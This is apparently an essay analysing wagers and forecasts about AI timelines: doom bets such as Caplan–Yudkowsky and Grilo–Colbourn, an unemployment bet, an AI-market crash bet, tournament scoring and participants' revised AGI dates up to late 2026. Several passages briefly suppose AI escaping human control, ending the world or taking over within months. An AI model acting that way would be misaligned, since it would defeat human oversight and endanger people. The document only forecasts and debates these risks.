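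By early 2023, Barnett had moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. The bet was mostly about the first kind of AI, so he could lose it badly and still expect to wait more than two decades for the second. About three years after the offer, a reader noticed that the test-score and mathematics milestones had all been met, but the dishwashing-robot and Tesla milestones, the two that required AI to work reliably in the physical world, had not.

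Anyone choosing a milestone should therefore read the test questions, check how they are scored and extend the existing trend before offering odds. Barnett did most of this only after offering the bet. AI may pass even a well-chosen test long before the economic change the test is meant to indicate, so including some milestones closer to that change also helps.

### How much the bettors could lose

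Barnett and Besiroglu lost $1,000 between them. One commenter called such a sum "basically nothing", but another replied that $1,000 could be nearly lifesaving for some people. Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins their bet, so Brundage will give away $20,000 either way. The only difference if he loses is that he won't choose the charity.

Even with larger stakes, long bets can tie up money for a low return. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 by risking $1,500 for almost eight years. If he had set the money aside for that long, his return would have been under 4% a year, less than he might have expected from an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested a series of two-year contracts to reduce this problem. People who expect a catastrophe have even less reason to wait for their winnings.

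A large sum may also fail to attract an opponent. In 2022 Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet on AGI, with criteria that included the coding and proof-conversion tasks he later used in his bet with Brundage. Musk did not reply, though Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other experts joined in, raising the pool to $500,000, and that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's.

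Reputation probably mattered more than money to most of these bettors. Barnett worried that people would use a loss to say he was deeply wrong, although he had never been very confident of winning. He was later surprised that so few people had accepted such generous terms. A commenter wondered whether people who talked about short timelines really believed in them, but Barnett thought most had not looked at the tests closely enough to see how weak they were.

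## Bets on catastrophe and economic upheaval

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has an extra reason to turn down a bet, because nobody would be left to pay the winnings. When Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer in 2022, a commenter objected that money has no value to people who are dead. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich, or to make ordinary money worthless, would also have little use for the winnings.

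The usual solution is for the optimist to pay the pessimist now, and for the pessimist to repay more if the world still exists on an agreed date. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine. For $1 now, Jones suggested repaying $2 after 12 years if the pessimist could put up collateral, and perhaps $4 otherwise. These terms imply annual interest of about 6% and 12%, so about half of the higher rate covers the risk that the pessimist never pays.

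In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet that became the model for later ones. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year, so Caplan (2017) saw this mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. He thought such high rates very unlikely, but far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

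The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted, half jokingly, to use Caplan's winning streak to benefit humanity. He warned readers that his side did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the arrangement differed from an ordinary loan. Robin Hanson, another economist, had made much the same objection to an earlier scheme of Yudkowsky's for betting on the apocalypse, saying that prices in such a market would mostly reflect interest rates. Yudkowsky came to agree.

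### The Grilo–Colbourn bet

In 2024 Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a much larger bet of this kind. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in 10 million a year. As Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo plans to give the money to an animal welfare charity.

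Let *q* be the chance that Colbourn has to repay. If a euro is equally useful to him now and later, he gains €10,000 and expects to lose *q* × €20,000, so the bet favors him when *q* is below one half.

But a euro now is usually worth more than a euro later. Let *v* be the number of inflation-adjusted euros in January 2028 that Colbourn would consider as good as €1 in mid-2024. The bet then favors him when *q* is below *v* ÷ 2:

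| What €1 in 2024 is worth to Colbourn in 2028 | He gains if the chance of repaying is below |
|---|---|
| €1.00 | 50% |
| €1.20 (it earns 5% a year above inflation) | 60% |
| €1.42 (it earns 10% a year above inflation) | 71% |
| More than €2.00 | Any chance, even certainty |

Colbourn gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay, which is the break-even point in the first row. He also thought humanity had about a 50% chance of surviving more than five years. If the danger is spread evenly over those five years, the chance of surviving until the end of 2027 is about 60%, which is the break-even point in the second row. On either estimate, the bet was roughly fair to him financially.

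But he also expected his investments to more than double in value if the world survived, and he thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than one twice as large in 2028. That puts him in the last row, where the bet is worthwhile even for someone sure the world will survive, so his acceptance is weak evidence that he expected extinction.

Grilo keeps his savings in a global share fund and assumed it would return 5% a year after inflation, so he needed at least a 60% chance of being paid for the bet to match the fund. He considered the chance of extinction negligible, so his main risk was that Colbourn would survive but not pay. On average, he expected to receive about 90% of the possible payout, or €18,000 for the €10,000 he had given.

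One commenter doubted that anybody could accept such a bet in good faith. The commenter argued that a person who expects the world to end within four years should spend everything on preventing it, and worry about unpaid debts only if the world survives. Colbourn answered that people destroying shared resources for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo added that he expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as it had in 2024, so Colbourn would have no new reason to default. If the risk comes to look much worse, Colbourn might be more tempted to spend the money he owes.

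Collateral would protect the optimist, but a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend than without the bet, which defeats the purpose. A house works better as collateral because its owner can go on living in it, but Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract.

A later agreement is structured as a conditional gift instead of a wager, to make the promise easier to enforce. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (2025), the forum user bruce describes giving $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for Colbourn's promise to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion humans are alive at the time. bruce does not guarantee that a court would uphold the agreement. The payments imply interest of about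 20% a year above inflation, about the same as in Colbourn's bet with Grilo.

Caplan has since made a bet with Colbourn too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), he reports paying Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Colbourn has less than four years to repay double, compared with Yudkowsky's 13, which raises the implied interest rate from 5.5% to at least 19%.

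### Why people with short timelines refuse

Many people who expect AGI soon reject these terms, most often because they could borrow more cheaply. A commenter told Colbourn that he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later. Extinction would cancel that debt as well as the bet, so the cheaper loan is the better deal however likely someone thinks extinction is.

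Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose his collateral. Even at 15%, he would owe less than €17,000 by January 2028. He mainly wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and he thought the bet would be a success if the attention led even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. Another commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a judgment about probabilities when its main purpose is publicity.

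Kokotajlo made the same point about loans when Grilo suggested a prepaid bet on superintelligence. Grilo calculated the terms, including the return on his own investments, and agreed that Kokotajlo would do better with a loan. Kokotajlo had already made several prepaid bets, worth about $1,000 in total, but said they had not been rational and that he had made them only to prove he was serious.

Caplan says he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. Grilo put a similar question to Kokotajlo, who replied that his family had put off paying its student loans and that he had bought a car on credit with the longest repayment period available. He had not looked into borrowing on a larger scale. His answer is some evidence that he acts on his forecast, but it falls well short of the massive borrowing Caplan describes.

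Grilo also offered Kokotajlo an ordinary bet on whether Metaculus would recognize superintelligence by the end of 2028, with the loser paying $10,000 after that date. Kokotajlo objected that money would be worth far less to him after superintelligence. He compared the offer to a bet on nuclear war in which the winner receives $10,000 moments after the government tells everyone to take shelter. Grilo replied that donations could still do good in a world with superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepted that they might do some good, but thought people would make most of the important decisions about AI safety before Metaculus recognized superintelligence.

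The wording also favored Grilo. Another forum user pointed out that superintelligence could exist in 2027 without anyone recognizing it until 2030, in which case someone who had forecast the date correctly would lose.

One way around these problems is to bet on a milestone that comes before the catastrophe. Helm-Burger, who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's bet for 2030, did not ask for money up front because he was betting only on "frightening progress" by then. Another forecaster asked Grilo for $50,000 immediately and offered to repay $75,000 if AI could not do the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. Grilo declined because the sum was a large part of his savings and because he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by then. He doubted that this would make the economy grow explosively.

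### US unemployment in 2027

Grilo has therefore looked for bets on the effects that short timelines are supposed to have. In May 2025 he made one with the superforecaster David Manheim on US unemployment. If the monthly rate averages more than 8% over 2027, Grilo will give $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim will give $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Grilo had first suggested stakes five times as large.

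Grilo (2025) notes in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* that his side is worthwhile if his chance of winning is above two thirds. Manheim needs a chance above one third, and he described the bet as close to fair by his own estimate, which suggests he put the chance of such high unemployment at about a third. Before they settled the terms, Grilo had given a median forecast of about 4% for the 2027 unemployment rate, and Manheim had given one above 6%.

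Manheim's forecast was only partly about AI. He expected AI to displace some workers, but he was also pessimistic about US economic policy and saw a growing risk of recession. If AI companies kept doing well, they would probably take people's jobs, and if they did badly, the stock market and then the economy might crash. Because he could win the bet either way, a win would not show that AGI was near.

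Thomas Kwa, a commenter who preferred Grilo's side, thought there was too little time for robots to take over physical work and that growth from AGI would create other jobs. He added that "2029 could be a different story". Grilo then offered him the same odds for 2029 at five times the stakes, but Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view on unemployment.

Manheim's side of the bet looked weak by late 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. If unemployment is still 4% in January 2027 and then rises steadily, it will have to pass 12% by December for the year's average to exceed 8%.

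The official unemployment rate can miss some of the damage to employment, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have recently looked for it. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), Rainey explains that the rate fell that month because people left the labor force, even though the number of jobs also fell slightly. About 5.5 million people outside the labor force wanted a job in November. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7%, still below the 8% in the bet, so Manheim's forecast would still be wrong.

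### A crash in the AI market

Remmelt, an AI safety organizer, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, bet on trouble of a different kind. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Remmelt risks $5,000 to win $25,000 if the market crashes by the end of 2026. A crash means that at least two of these three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
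- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- NVIDIA's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the start of the bet to the end of 2026.

Remmelt would gain on average only if his chance of winning was above one in six. He put that chance at about one in four, while Abramovitch put it at about 4%. Eleven days after they announced the bet, Remmelt lowered his estimate to one in eight because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. By that estimate, he would lose $1,250 on average, but he kept to the agreement.

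The criteria did not fit Remmelt's theory well. He expected investors to stop funding companies that were losing billions, and thought customers might mostly keep their subscriptions. That kind of crash could leave OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue far above the limits. He had wanted to use investment figures, but Abramovitch worried that interest rates, tariffs or a general market decline could distort them. They compromised on revenue, and Remmelt got favorable odds in return.

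Abramovitch had effectively won by early 2026. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion by the end of that year. Both companies had probably passed their limits for 2026 within the first two months, so two of the three conditions could no longer be met even if NVIDIA collapsed. Abramovitch asked Remmelt for payment.

Remmelt's loss provides almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive, since both men expected AI to develop more gradually than *AI 2027* describes. They disagreed about whether customers and investors would keep paying for AI.

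### Expecting AGI soon and betting on a normal economy

The unemployment bet is more closely related to the timeline dispute, but it also depends on how quickly employers replace people and whether those people find other work. For example, someone might think AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 20% chance of pushing average unemployment above 8% that year. Leaving recessions aside, this person would give Manheim only a 12% chance of winning and should take Grilo's side. A reader who fully believed *AI 2027* could also take Grilo's side, because in that scenario the dramatic effects reach the wider economy only in 2028.

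Longer deadlines give AI's effects more time to appear, but also give unrelated events more time to affect the result. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes the writer Freddie deBoer's offer to bet Scott Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, as measured by unemployment, output, wages and inequality. Some readers complained that deBoer couldn't lose because he had set the unemployment limit too high, at 18%. He answered that the rate had reached 15% in 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had struggled to find limits that another such disaster wouldn't break.

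Holden Karnofsky, whose essays the skeptics read in the 2023 project, made a bet with Caplan that he can win whether the upheaval is good or bad. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take growth of about 7% a year. Caplan will judge the result, and has promised to count goods that AI systems make in outer space for their own purposes. The bet does not solve the problem of collecting after a catastrophe, because nobody has to pay if either man dies before the result is clear.

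## How the forecasts and the forecasters had fared by late 2026

It is too early to score the long-range forecasts from these exchanges or to settle Karnofsky and Caplan's bet. But by late 2026, many shorter-range forecasts had come due, and several of the best-known participants had published new estimates of when AGI will arrive.

### Scores from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

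On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
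| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so an onlooker who had trusted the two groups equally should favor the experts by 3.7 to one after it. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to one, but this is valid only if the four surprises were independent. All four resulted from better language models, so the right ratio is probably much closer to that for a single question.

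The experts lost their advantage on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists in both AI and climate were more optimistic about their technology than the superforecasters were. The overall score averages the AI questions, where that optimism made their forecasts more accurate, with the climate questions, where it made them less accurate.

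Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did no better than extending the trend.

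Short-term accuracy did not indicate whose long-term forecasts to trust, although the organizers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero.

I think the choice of questions explains much of this. Worried and unworried participants had mostly agreed about the next few years, so the results could not distinguish between them. On many questions, people also scored well by expecting nothing unusual, whereas a forecast of extinction depends entirely on how likely someone thinks a very unusual event is. Estimates of AI risk also depend on whether people will be able to control advanced AI, and questions about test scores or hydrogen prices could not measure that. The lack of a correlation is therefore no evidence for or against the worried participants' views.

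Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

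### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who followed AI closely did better on one-year forecasts. Around the end of 2024, 421 people made predictions about 2025 for the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI found that their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five tests. On FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, the research tasks that METR used in its pilot, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were slightly too high for a programming test and too low for tests of hacking and computer use.

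Within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later. Cotra, whose median in the 2023 dialogue was 13 years, came third. Kokotajlo, whose median was four years, came 41st, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He was at a disadvantage because he had answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Among the 138 people who answered before the announcement, he came eighth.

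Epoch AI points out that a person's AGI timeline also depends on what they think the tests measure. Lifland and Erdil might predict the same score for next year and still expect AGI to arrive decades apart, because Erdil thinks an AI with high scores is further from doing real jobs than Lifland thinks it is. Their one-year forecasts of test scores therefore can't show whose timeline is right.

The survey's biggest error was about revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error, because tripling the true starting figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

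In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasters over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic. Advances they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

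Todd had also underestimated progress. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. The error was much larger in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

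Todd argued for short timelines in early 2025 and chose which forecasts to compare, so the comparison is not impartial. Still, most of it rests on published numbers. Todd also includes evidence for the other side, noting that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by late 2026.

### Erdil's slow world and Kokotajlo's fast one

The same combination of surprising technical progress and an ordinary economy makes it hard to score the two futures that Erdil and Kokotajlo described in 2023. In Erdil's median world, AI might win Olympiad gold within five years. It took less than two. He also thought a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had reached that rate by the end of 2025. According to Todd, Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, well past Erdil's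 ten-year mark after only three years.

Erdil's description of the technology has been more accurate than his dates. He expected AI's abilities to be very uneven, and Wiblin's review found that they still were in mid-2026. Erdil also expected that AI would not have transformed the economy by then.

AI research fits Erdil's view less well, since he doubted that AI would greatly speed up its own development. In late 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end of that range would easily fit Erdil's view.

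Kokotajlo's six-stage scenario, which he had not offered as his median forecast, was about a year too early. In it, people were leaving agents to write and debug code in the background by the third quarter of 2024, but Anthropic did not release its coding agent, Claude Code, until 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, nine months after its release.

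In the scenario, some people were also saying by the third quarter of 2025 that researchers at the leading AI companies had become twice as productive. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a randomized trial by METR in which software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, though she didn't expect that to last. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at AI companies twice as fast, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The evidence behind his estimate varied widely. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic employees had put the speed-up at about 4 times.

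In the scenario, the last two stages, automated AI research and superintelligence, arrive by the third quarter of 2026. Neither had happened by late that year.

The delay also affects how to read the three participants' conditional forecasts. Erdil had said that if stage 4 happened by late 2025, he would put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 30%. In November 2026 he put the chance of an explosion of software progress within three years at 10% to 20%. The two forecasts may be consistent, because stage 4 arrived late and without continual learning, which left less time before 2027. But for the same reasons, the exercise never provided the clean test Kokotajlo had hoped for.

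*AI 2027*, the much longer scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, is easier to compare with events because it contains many dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. As more data came in, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

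In November the group calculated that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. This figure covers one measure at one company, while the August range combines many. Revenue was also ahead. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, far less than Anthropic was earning by then.

### The participants' later estimates

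Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later over about a year, then moved it earlier again. In January 2025, over a year after the dialogue with Cotra and Erdil, his median was still 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists medians of 2028 that February, the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 by January 2026. In April 2026 he moved his median about 18 months earlier because coding agents were improving faster than he had expected. By November he and all his co-authors thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

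Erdil's estimates have kept getting earlier. In 2023 his median for automating remote work was 40 years away. By March 2025 it was 30 years, partly because revenue had grown faster than he expected. He next published a figure of 20 years, which he got by extrapolating NVIDIA's revenue. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted in late November, Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

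His estimate for the next few years has changed much less. In March 2025 he gave a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade. In November 2026 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software-driven explosion by about the same time. The two events are different, but either would make AI extremely capable before 2030. Because the deadline is closer, an unchanged 15% implies a higher chance each year, about 5% instead of 3.4%. He had become less skeptical, which is easy to miss from that probability alone.

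Before joining METR, where she now works, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI better than the top human experts at every remote task would probably arrive in the early 2030s. In 2023, her median forecast for a somewhat easier milestone was 2036.

Cotra has since found one of her short-range forecasts too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks, METR's estimate for a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five. She warns that such measurements had become very noisy because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models. The 95% interval for this estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours.

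Two other participants abruptly changed their views after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. In 2022, Christiano had given transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. Patel, who had doubted that models could learn on the job quickly enough, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

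Neither Barnett nor Besiroglu appears to have published a comparable date in late 2026, so it is unclear whether their forecasts have shifted with the others'.

| Participant | Estimate at the exchange | Later estimates | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027, remote jobs (Nov 2023) | 2027 (Jan 2025), 2028 (Feb 2025), end of 2029 (Aug 2025), Dec 2030 (Jan 2026), about mid-2029 (Apr 2026); AI research probably automated in 2027 (Nov 2026) | A colleague's argument about what tests miss; slower progress in 2025; better coding agents in 2026; METR's report |
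| Cotra | 2036, remote jobs (Nov 2023) | Early 2030s, AI better than top experts at remote tasks (before Mar 2026) | Agents beat her software forecasts (Mar 2026), but she gave no new date for AGI then |
| Erdil | 2063, remote jobs (Nov 2023) | 2055 (Mar 2025), about 2045 (Apr 2025), 2040 for full automation (Nov 2026) | AI companies' revenue; NVIDIA's revenue trend |
| Barnett | 2035–2040, US growth above 5% (Mar 2025) | No comparable late-2026 figure | None |
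| Besiroglu | About 2040, remote work (Apr 2025) | No comparable late-2026 figure | None |
| Lifland | 2035, strong AGI (Nov 2025) | About mid-2033 (Apr 2026); AI research probably automated in 2027 (Nov 2026) | Better coding agents; METR's report |
| Christiano | 25% by 2040, transformative AI (2022) | AI takeover possible within 6–12 months (Nov 2026) | METR's report |
| Patel | Even odds by 2032, AI that learns a job like a person (Jun 2025) | Superintelligence by 2030 (Nov 2026) | METR's report |

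The milestones differ from row to row, and often within a row. An AI that can do a researcher's job might still be unable to do most others, a possibility Cotra and Erdil had disagreed about at stage 5. Kokotajlo's group gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

In 2023, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median forecasts were 36 years apart. By November 2026, the gap was about 13 years, with Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil expecting full automation in 2040. But Erdil's expected wait, which was ten times as long as Kokotajlo's in 2023, was now more than ten times as long.

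Their probabilities for the near future, however, have converged. In 2023 Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 6%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 16. In 2026 Kokotajlo gave a software-driven explosion within about three years a chance of just over 50% and Erdil gave it 10% to 20%, so their odds differed by a factor of roughly four to nine. The comparison is inexact because the two events are not quite the same.

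I think the probabilities are the better guide to what the two would want done. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought that a 20% chance was high enough to require a serious plan. They still disagreed about whether it was too early to pause AI development, and about how well AI would treat people once it was much more powerful.

The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts have also moved closer together, and the superforecasters' median is now the earlier of the two. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026 in which the superforecasters' median for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

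The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The question was when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median is later, in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between these points puts their unconditional median at about 2057.

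The reversal between the groups is less significant than it looks, because the tournament defined advanced AI quite differently and only nine AI experts gave a date. The 2026 panel counted economists and policy researchers as experts alongside AI scientists and industry leaders, and this change in who counted as an expert could explain part of the experts' later date.

The institute got firmer evidence by asking twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. Answers used a ten-point scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 points to 0.17. Because the same people answered the same question, a new definition or a new panel cannot explain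 the change.

But the panel's dates were still far from those of the AI Futures Project. The survey came about six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and it is too early to know whether the report changed the panelists' minds. If it didn't, the largest disagreement about timelines would be between the wider panel and the much smaller group of people who track the automation of AI research, not between superforecasters and experts as it was before.

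### What news did and what argument did

Most changes in the forecasts seem to have been responses to news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares several researchers' successive forecasts. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their forecasts to earlier dates, with Besiroglu among the exceptions. During 2025, only Todd moved to an earlier date, while several others moved to later ones. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it to an earlier date.

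Shared news is a simpler explanation for these shifts than separate debates, which would be unlikely to move people with very different views together. But these people also read one another's forecasts. Kokotajlo made a more cautious estimate of how fast coding speed-ups were growing than the data suggested to him, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. FutureSearch could also include only people who publish precise forecasts and update them, and most famous figures in AI do not.

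Arguments changed some forecasts, mostly when they came from colleagues. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed about the gap between test scores and real work. But he suspected that he found it convincing because events had already shaped his intuitions, especially a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He reported his median of late 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. That might reflect good arguments or social pressure, and he no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind.

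None of these changes is recorded as the result of an organized exchange with opponents. This is weak evidence that the exchanges had no effect, because people may not notice where an idea came from. The AI Futures Project also reconstructed some of the history later. For example, Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance he once gave to human-level AI by 2040.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that argument has so little effect because each side already has a theory of why the other makes mistakes. People who expect slow change have watched others predict a revolution with every new technology, so a detailed story about fast progress sounds to them like the same error. People who expect fast change have heard many vague appeals to bottlenecks, and when they look into a particular one, they usually conclude that it would slow growth somewhat but not hold it near 2% a year.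 Cotra added that there had not been much dialogue and that more of it, tied to near-term observations, might help.

METR's report on Anthropic was an observation of that kind, and it changed people's views within days. Mowshowitz argues that many should have changed their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. This seems partly fair, but outsiders had good reason to discount companies' claims about themselves, whereas METR's researchers had examined the evidence from inside Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo's own model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

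The November forecasts may be hard to score even after their dates have passed. They are conditional on nobody substantially slowing AI development on purpose, yet the forecasters are urging companies to do that. If companies pause in 2027 and no automated researcher appears, Kokotajlo and Lifland could reasonably say that their condition wasn't met, and Erdil that one wouldn't have appeared anyway.
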